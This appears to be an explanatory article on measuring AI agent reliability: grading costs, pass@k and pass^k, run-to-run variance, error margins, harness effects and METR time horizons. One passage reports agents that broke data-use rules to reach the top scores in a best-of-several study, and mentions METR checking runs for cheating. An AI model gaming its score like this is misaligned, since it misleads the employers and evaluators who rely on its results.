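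Two of the researchers regraded one deliverable from each of 50 random projects to look for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. With a sample of that size, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%. If it were, the best agent, whose measured automation rate was 2.5%, would really have completed about 8% of the projects, which still means failing at most of the work.

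The maintainers did not have the usual automatic checks, because METR used old versions of the projects. They had to rely on reading the code and on knowing that it had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR also did a small check of code that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected acceptable code for only one issue.

### The cost of an expert's time

GDPval's 1,980 comparisons each take an expert an hour or more, which adds up to about 2,000 hours for each model. The Remote Labor Index needs up to about 137 hours per agent, because evaluators work faster and judge each project at most three times. The time required keeps samples small. In the original Remote Labor Index results, the first and last agents were four projects apart, so their order could easily have been luck. The maintainers in METR's study covered only three of the 12 software projects in SWE-bench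 Verified, although the models' test scores on that part were close to their scores on the whole benchmark.

In a 2026 report, RAND, a US research institute, found that a model judge with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Experts are harder to replace. OpenAI's automatic grader for its GDPval benchmark agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with one another, but it was less accurate on the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues, who created GDPval, offer the grader for convenience and still recommend human experts.

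An employer also pays for review whenever she uses an agent. Suppose a professional lets the agent try once, reviews the result, and does the job herself if the agent's work isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate her expected time as:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the agent's working time, R is the review time, w is the agent's win rate and H is the time the professional needs to do the job alone. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109 minutes, w is about 39% and H is 404 minutes. The expected total, M + R + (1 − w) × H, is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produces a deliverable 90 times faster than the professional, but she saves only 11% of her time. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, she would need about 464 minutes, which is longer than doing the job alone. An agent as fast as GPT-5 saves her time only if its win rate is above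 28%.

The formula assumes that she redoes every job the agent loses, even when its work was usable. If she redid only the unfit 18%, the total would fall to about 186 minutes, less than half the time she needs alone. Neither calculation accounts for catastrophic mistakes that she fails to notice.

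## How consistent is an agent across repeated runs, and how many runs are enough?

An expert who approves a spreadsheet has judged only one run. If the office manager gave the agent the same folder of receipts again, it might open the files in a different order, misread a different amount and produce a different spreadsheet. Evaluators measure this variation by restoring the environment, repeating the task and counting the successes.

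### Counting successes

Three measures summarise the counts. **pass@1** is the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt, averaged over attempts if there are several. **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and **pass^k** (read as "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. All three are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

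Suppose an agent tries one folder eight times and succeeds six times, and the manager wants to know the chance that two runs would both succeed. Eight runs form 28 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 15 of these pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. Only one pair consists of the two failures, so at least one run succeeded in the other 27, and pass@2 is 27/28, or about 96%.

The same method works for any number of runs n and successes c. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then:

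pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For a task with n runs and c successes, C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k runs, C(c, k) is the number of groups with only successes, and C(n − c, k) is the number with only failures. The evaluator calculates the result for each task and then averages over the tasks. Each task needs at least k runs, so three runs per task are too few to calculate pass^8.

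Squaring the observed success rate is simpler, but on average it overestimates the chance that two runs both succeed. Here, squaring 75% gives 56%. If the true chance of success is 75%, two runs both succeed 56.3% of the time, but the squared rate from eight runs averages 58.6%, because a lucky count raises the square by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Counting pairs avoids this error because every pair has the right chance of containing two successes.

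pass@k is useful when somebody can tell a good attempt from a bad one, as when a programmer has tests and can discard the code that fails them. A customer who asks for a refund gets one run and can't discard it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for this kind of work. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, completed 61.2% of the simulated shop's tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

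That model is long out of date, but the gap showed how much variation an average can hide. Some of the gap probably came from the simulated customer, whose wording changed from run to run.

### Three attempts at the same task

The December 2026 update of *ShellBench* covers 19 models and 84,600 runs, with three attempts at each task for every combination of model, harness and effort setting. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of individual attempts. It passed at least once in 75.1% of the sets of three attempts, and all three times in 48.8%.

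If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts would be 1 − 0.375³, or about 95%, and the chance of three passes would be 0.625³, or about 24%. The table compares these figures with the observed results. The shares for exactly one and exactly two passes follow from the published figures, since they must add up to the remaining 26.3% of sets and bring the average success rate to 62.5%.

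| Passes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If every task had a 62.5% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| 0 | 24.9% | 5.3% |

The tasks differ greatly in difficulty for this model. It passed about half of them in all three runs, failed a quarter in all three, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. The share of tasks that it could either pass or fail is probably larger than a quarter, because a task with a 90% chance of success on each run still has a 73% chance of being passed three times in a row.

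GPT-6 Astra therefore falls between the steady agent and the erratic agent in the receipts example. Based on the shares in the table, it passes the same task again about 86% of the time after one pass, but only about 23% of the time after one failure. An employer who reruns failed jobs should expect far fewer of them to succeed than the overall score of 62.5% suggests.

Models with similar pass rates on single attempts can differ in consistency. In the OpenClaw harness, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 49.3% of single attempts and Muse Wonder Full passed 48.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all three attempts in 32.3% of sets of three, compared with 24.3% for Muse Wonder Full. Across all combinations of model and harness, *ShellBench* reports that agents passed 42.9% of single attempts, passed at least once in 59.9% of sets of three, and passed all three times in 26.5%.

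Some of this variation may come from the judge. Koc points out that it graded each run only once. If the judge errs on 2% of criteria, as assumed earlier, an agent that does flawless work on a task with eight criteria would pass all three attempts only 62% of the time (0.98²⁴).

In other tests, most of the variation came from the agent. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed the automatic checks in every run on 15 cases, in no run on one, and in only some runs on 16. The researchers attributed 60.5% of the variation in the overall score to these checks, and much of the rest to other parts of the score.

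GPT-6 Astra has been much more consistent on other work. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how quickly agents operate a computer, ran it five times at low effort on 50 tasks from OSWorld. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so 48 of the 50 tasks had the same outcome every time. A pass^k from one benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to different work, even for the same model.

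### Why identical runs differ

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called **temperature** controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature, the software often picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one, so we might expect an agent that starts from the same files to produce the same run every time.

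In practice, a model can give different answers to the same input, partly because computers round numbers. In computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A model adds up many such values, and the order of the additions can depend on how many users' requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. An analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies the changing server load as the main reason that hosted models give different answers to the same input.

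A small change in wording might only slightly alter a sentence in a chatbot's answer, but every later step in an agent's run builds on the changed text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero in which an agent had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check".

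The first run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. One pair of runs can't prove that the choice of verb caused the failure, but early differences were typical. With one of the models, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature zero.

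The environment adds further variation, for example when a search returns new results or a tool times out.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to make results look stable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variation, because it changes the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. If employees will use the agent at its normal temperature, the evaluator should test it at that temperature.

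### How far a benchmark score moves

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between repeated runs, using 60,000 runs in total. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% in one harness at temperature zero.

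If a developer changes an agent and its score rises by two points on a single run of the benchmark, the change may have had no effect. The spread could be smaller for today's best agents on the same benchmark, because the models in this study are weak by current standards and an agent that solves nearly every task has less room to vary.

An agent's results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than its overall score does. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, reports two runs of the same model at temperature zero in which 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. If changes in either direction are equally likely, most cancel out, and 113 of them would typically move the overall score by only about one percentage point. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the agent will repeat its success on a particular task.

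Stable overall scores make broad rankings more trustworthy. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents tried to make programs run faster in three rounds of the same tasks. Each agent's result on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, while some of those in between swapped places.

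### More tasks or more runs?

Repeated runs show how much luck there is in an agent's results on a given set of tasks. An employer also wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, and that depends on how many tasks the evaluator has tried. If she tries n tasks once each and the agent completes a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

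With 100 tasks and a score of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 10 points, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks, and a margin of three points requires about 1,000 tasks.

Running 100 tasks ten times each does not justify putting 1,000 into the formula, because ten runs of one task are not ten independent pieces of evidence about other tasks. The steady agent, for example, fails on the same 20 folders every time, so after the first pass through all 100 folders, the manager learns nothing more from further passes about its success on new ones.

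Miller separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If an evaluator runs each of n tasks r times, the margin becomes:

margin = 1.96 × √((B + W/r)/n)

B measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and W measures how much the results vary between runs of the same task. Repeating runs shrinks only W. Both can be worked out from pass@1 and pass^2:

W = pass@1 − pass^2

B = pass^2 − (pass@1)²

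For GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, pass@1 is 0.625 and pass^2 is about 0.537, so W is 0.088 and B is 0.147. These figures combine results from several harnesses and effort settings, so the margins below are approximate.

| Test | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 9.5 points |
| 100 tasks, 3 times each | 300 | 8.2 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 times each | 1,000 | 7.7 points |
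| 300 tasks, once each | 300 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 | 3.0 points |

An evaluator who wants an accurate average should therefore spend her budget on new tasks. But a single run of each task can't show how consistent the agent is, and a realistic task often costs far more to build than to run. A sensible compromise is to use as many tasks as she can afford and run each a few times.

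Tasks can also be related. If half of the manager's 100 folders come from the same hotel chain, an agent that misreads the chain's receipts may fail on all 50, so the folders hold less information than 100 unrelated ones. In one reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. All of these margins are also valid only if the tasks are a random sample of the work that the employer cares about, so they don't cover errors from a poor choice of tasks.

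### Comparing two agents

Suppose agent A completes 60 of 100 tasks and agent B completes 70. If each agent had its own set of tasks, the margin on the ten-point difference would be about 13 points, so B's lead could easily be luck. If both agents tried the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| A succeeds | 57 | 3 |
| A fails | 13 | 27 |

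The agents had the same result on 84 tasks, and B won 13 of the other 16. Pairing the results by task reduces the margin of error on the difference to about 8 points, which is less than B's lead, so the evaluator has fairly good evidence that B is better. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra runs. Pairing works because two agents usually do badly on the same tasks, and it would not help if they did well on completely different ones.

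A developer who wants to know if a change has improved an agent on one fixed benchmark faces only the luck of the runs. To detect a true difference of d points, with an 80% chance of noticing it and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs roughly this many passes through the benchmark:

passes = 16 × (s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the score between passes. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical s of 1.5 points, so detecting a two-point difference takes about nine passes for each version, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. On SWE-bench Verified, nine passes are 4,500 runs. A ten-point difference may be detectable in a single pass.

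Results on single jobs are noisier. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same combination than average scores differed between combinations. When the researchers compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the combinations apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

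In the same study, three runs were too few to show which agent was best, but keeping the best of three results gave a clearly better program than running the agent once. Pass@k describes this situation, where an agent gets several attempts and only the best one counts. Here, the best attempt was chosen by its score on separate data.

But choosing the highest score also rewards cheating. In ten of the 312 runs, the delivered program broke the rules on how it could use the data, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore recommend rejecting the rule-breaking runs before choosing. An employer who keeps the best of several attempts needs such a check, because more attempts give her more chances to pick a result that looks good for the wrong reason.

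### Ruling out rare failures

Sometimes the average matters less than a rare disaster, such as an agent that pays an invoice twice. Suppose an agent does 20 jobs without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of the clean record comes from solving:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for larger values of n. Twenty runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, and 300 with a rate as high as 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

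The office manager has 100 folders a month, so 3,000 runs are two and a half years of work. At ShellBench's estimated average of $1.10 a run for GPT-6 Astra, the model alone would cost about $3,300, and grading would probably cost more. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of good runs would raise about 30 false alarms, and somebody would have to check each one. If the grader missed real failures, the clean record would not show that the agent is reliable.

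The runs also need to resemble the agent's future work and be largely independent of one another. Running the agent 100 times on each of 30 folders produces 3,000 runs but gives little evidence of how it would handle a 31st folder. For most employers, limiting the harm from a failure, for example by requiring approval for every payment, is more practical than proving that a failure almost never happens.

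### Which agent does the score describe?

Even a precise score applies only to the set-up that produced it. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in seven harnesses on 350 real software problems, with three runs of every combination. The largest difference between harnesses was for Qwen 3.6-flash, which solved 38.5% of the problems in one and 62.8% in another, a gap of 24.3 points. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a gap of 27.4 points from the same benchmark, but the current version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* no longer gives that figure.

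In ShellBench, the gap between a typical model's best and worst harness was 8.3 points. Claude Code was the worst of the five harnesses for GPT-6 Astra and the best for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The harnesses' average scores range only from 42.2% to 44.7%, but those averages combine 18 models and can hide such differences. The table shows some of the gaps in both studies.

| Benchmark | Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Gap in points |
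|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claw-SWE-Bench | Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 |
| ShellBench | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 19.6% | 35.4% | 15.8 |
| ShellBench | GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 65.3% | 9.9 |
| ShellBench | GPT-6.2 Astra | 56.6% | 60.6% | 4.0 |

Even if all five harnesses were equally good, the usual variation between runs would produce a gap of about two to three points with ShellBench's 900 runs for each combination. Most of the typical 8.3-point gap therefore probably comes from real differences between the harnesses.

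The two studies therefore agree more closely than it appears from their headline figures. In Claw-SWE-Bench, the Hermes harness was best and GenericAgent worst for all three models, so averaging over the models would still leave a gap of about 15 points. In ShellBench, the differences between harnesses partly cancel out.

The choice of model still matters more when the models differ widely. Within a single ShellBench harness, the best and worst models typically scored 47.9 points apart. Among the five highest-scoring models, though, the typical gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. An employer choosing among a few leading models could gain as much from trying another harness as from trying another model.

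Small technical details can have a larger effect than either. Zheng and colleagues first asked GLM 5.1, running in OpenClaw, to write out its code changes in a strict text format. It solved 19.3% of the problems, and in 69.1% of cases the testing software could not apply the changes. When the model edited the files directly and a program recorded the changes, it solved 71.2%.

The choice of harness can also change the cost considerably, even when success rates are similar, as Arena found when it tested 21 combinations of model and harness on programming tasks. Success rates may have been close partly because some of the tasks were too easy to reveal differences between the harnesses. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the strongest combination succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on one of the two sets of tasks. ShellBench shows the same pattern on harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated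 $0.60 a run in the Pi harness and $1.94 in OpenClaw, where it scored about three points lower.

Effort settings also affect the pass rate. In the Pi harness, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 48.7% of ShellBench runs at the lowest setting the researchers tried and 70.0% at the highest.

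## How does reliability change as the job gets longer?

A pass rate also depends on how long the jobs are. An agent that handles ten receipts well may fail on a folder of forty, because it has more chances to make a mistake. Short tests are cheaper to build and run, so an employer often knows how an agent does on short jobs and wants to predict how it would do on long ones.

### One mistake in a hundred steps

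Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 70-step job about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.50). On a 100-step job, roughly the length of the receipts run, it succeeds 37% of the time, but it would succeed 90% of the time if it got 99.9% of steps right. So a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy can determine whether an agent is useful for a long job.

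The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, none of which is quite true of real work. If the only risky step is converting the amount on the one foreign receipt in the folder, adding thirty ordinary receipts hardly changes the chance of success.

Mistakes also tend to cluster in the same runs, as failed rubric criteria do, which leaves more runs without mistakes. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on average but all its mistakes fall in 10% of its 100-step runs, the other 90% succeed, compared with 37% under the formula.

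An agent can also complete longer jobs if it corrects its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage, and its success rate on a 100-step job rises to about 90%. That repair rate is realistic for a coding agent that can run tests and try again, but less so for an agent that sends payments.

### METR's time horizon

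Counting steps is an awkward way to measure a job's length, because one agent may open forty receipts one by one while another writes a program that reads them all. METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the **50% time horizon**, the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

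METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses estimates. An agent then tries each task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, a program fits a logistic curve to the results:

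P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the human time, H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so it doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also excludes jobs that anyone could easily split up, and would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the folder of receipts is mostly a task of a minute or two done forty times, even if it takes a bookkeeper over an hour. A horizon of ten hours therefore doesn't show that an agent can get a whole folder right. The simple formula is more useful here. If the agent gets each receipt right 98% of the time, it completes 45% of folders without a mistake (0.98⁴⁰).

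In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to the forum user tdo (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025). By March 2026, the 50% horizon had reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's Ajeya Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in the original paper.

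*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That figure was reconstructed from scores on Epoch's capabilities index, not measured by running agents on METR's tasks. It looks high, since GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. At the same ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 7 hours.

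Estimates for long tasks are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks, many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses, and the best agents were close to solving every task. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The new set contains longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human completion times are also estimates.

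Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 10 hours could then be 4 hours or 23. METR suspects an opposite error that makes its horizons too long, because its contractors come to each task without background and so probably take longer than a professional would in her own job.

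### A half-life for agents

An employer who wants to leave an agent alone with a job needs a much higher success rate than 50%, or even 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if one task in a hundred is impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to calculate such horizons in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that a very simple model could explain how agents did on METR's tasks. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, so its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive substance decays:

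P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, but he left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of work.

To find the longest task an agent completes with probability s, we turn the formula round:

t = H × log₂(1/s)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 80% horizon is 10 × 0.322, or about 3.2 hours.

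| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

So an agent that can do a long day's work half the time can be given only nine-minute tasks if it must succeed 99% of the time. The 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and Ord's model holds, agents would need another 22 months to reach 99% reliability on the tasks they now complete half the time.

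The model doesn't fit GPT-5 very well, though. A half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was 25. The two horizons are enough to work out METR's whole curve for GPT-5, with β at about 0.81, and compare it with Ord's:

| Length of task in human time | Half-life model | Curve through METR's two values |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
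| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 22 hours 50 minutes | 0.1% | 13% |

For 2-minute tasks, METR's curve predicts about three times as many failures for GPT-5 as the half-life model does. For very long tasks, it predicts a success rate more than a hundred times higher. Both sets of figures come from fitted curves rather than raw counts, so neither is certain at the extremes.

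Differences between tasks can explain why the real decline is more gradual. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every such task carried the same risk per minute, nearly all of them would have had mixed results.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is about 97 minutes. From that number alone, Ord's formula would predict a 1% success rate on 10-hour tasks, but the true rate is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the tasks with the 10-hour half-life. The 80% horizon is about 20 minutes instead of the predicted 31, the same kind of error as for GPT-5. So the risk of failure could be constant within each task even though the average risk across tasks is not.

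In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes a human, without assuming a formula in advance. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. This contradicts a constant risk of failure per human minute, under which an AI would be much more likely to fail a 30-minute task than a 2-minute one. It also makes GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes uncertain, because a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot in the flat range. In Fithian's analysis, increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

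### Code, web pages and documents

To test how length affects different kinds of work, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four lengths by estimated human time, with 33 tasks for each combination of length and domain. Every model was to try every task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The researchers proposed four measures:

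- The *reliability decay curve* shows how pass^k changes with the length of the task, though the published curves use pass@1.
- The *graceful degradation score* is the share of subtasks that the agent completes, weighted by importance.
- The *variance amplification factor* divides the variance of success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones.
- The *meltdown onset point* is the first step at which the agent's mix of tools becomes unusually varied, which the researchers take as a sign that it has lost its way.

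For example, one bug-fixing task gives 0.25 points for finding the cause, 0.35 for fixing the bug, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that finds the cause and fixes the bug but corrupts the data and fails the tests scores 0.60.

Average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 59.8% on those of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on those of 30 minutes to 2 hours. It was 52.1% on tasks of 2 hours or more, so the decline had stopped. The average graceful degradation scores show how much the domain matters:

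| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Reliability on document processing barely changed as tasks got longer. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, because models read faster than people. A software task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25. If each call succeeds 98% of the time, all the calls succeed in 89% of six-call tasks but only 67% of twenty-call tasks. Document processing still had the lowest score of the three domains on the shortest tasks, so its steady score across task lengths doesn't mean it was highly reliable.

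Part of the decline in other domains may come from the test harness, which stopped runs that used too many steps or read more than 120,000 tokens. Long tasks are the most likely to reach these limits. The models tested were also well behind today's best.

Most of the results for tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours contradict the researchers' conclusion that success falls faster than the pⁿ formula predicts. The researchers treat these tasks as four times as long as tasks of up to 5 minutes, so the formula's prediction is the short-task success rate to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted and two did worse. DeepSeek V3, for instance, passed 92.9% of the short tasks and 84.8% of the long ones, compared with a prediction of 74%. Four is also a low multiple for those lengths, and a higher one would reduce the predictions further. The results for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes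 support the conclusion better, with six models falling below the prediction.

Success declines faster than pⁿ only if the first mistake becomes more likely as the run goes on, or if small mistakes add up. Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed faster decline to mistakes that lead to further mistakes, but if the first mistake fails the task, later ones can't lower the success rate.

Two of the new measures are hard to interpret. One is the variance amplification factor, which was about 2.5 for the three strongest models and below 1 for the weakest. The study advises employers to prefer models with a high factor. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it rises as the success rate falls toward 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93% on shorter tasks to 83% on longer ones, which alone would give a factor of 2.2, close to the reported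 2.49. The factor therefore adds little information beyond the two success rates.

The meltdown measure is based on an agent's last five tool calls, and its threshold is so low that using different tools for four of them exceeds it. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests could trigger the measure while working normally. An agent that keeps repeating the same call could not, although the researchers describe such loops as typical meltdowns. This may be why DeepSeek V3, one of the best models on the longest tasks, was flagged for meltdowns in 19% of them, while several weak models were never flagged.

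The plain success rates are more useful to an employer. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the short tasks but 34.3% of the longest, while Llama 3.3 70B passed 74.7% and 54.5%. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest pass rate on the short tasks but came fourth on the longest. An employer who chose a model based on its short-task results could easily have picked the wrong one for long tasks.

Giving agents a place to keep notes didn't help either. In the second harness, the model could save observations, which then appeared in its instructions at every step. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, six of the ten models did worse with the notes and the other four did about the same. This is evidence against one simple kind of memory, and a better design might still help.

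### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested directly whether a model's earlier mistakes cause new ones. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any decline over many turns comes from carrying out the work. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total was already wrong.

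Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, even for models that were almost perfect at the start. The length of the conversation could have caused this by itself, so the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and compared accuracy at the same later turn. Models made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, and larger models were just as prone to this. Letting a model reason before it answered greatly reduced the effect, which is encouraging because today's leading agents generally reason before answering.

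This effect matters only when mistakes are small or repairable, since otherwise the first one has already ruined the job. If the office manager will accept a folder with two wrong amounts out of forty, an agent that makes more mistakes after its first wrong amount may make the folder unacceptable. Starting a fresh session with the corrected spreadsheet, without the record of the failed attempt, could then work better than telling the agent to carry on.

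### From ten receipts to forty

An employer can't predict how an agent will do on long jobs from its success rate on short ones alone. Suppose the agent gets 95% of ten-receipt folders entirely right. If every receipt carries the same independent risk, it should get 0.95⁴, or 81%, of forty-receipt folders right. If its failures come from a spreadsheet layout it can't read, the rate stays at 95% however many receipts there are. If it loses track of its work in long sessions, the rate could be far below 81%. The success rate on short folders is the same in all three cases, so the employer has to test the agent on some long ones.

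Extrapolating to a different kind of work is even riskier. Faisal reports Naam's calculation that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time for staff at OpenAI and Google would take a person about 9 to 16 minutes. These times are far shorter than the horizons measured on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic grading. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

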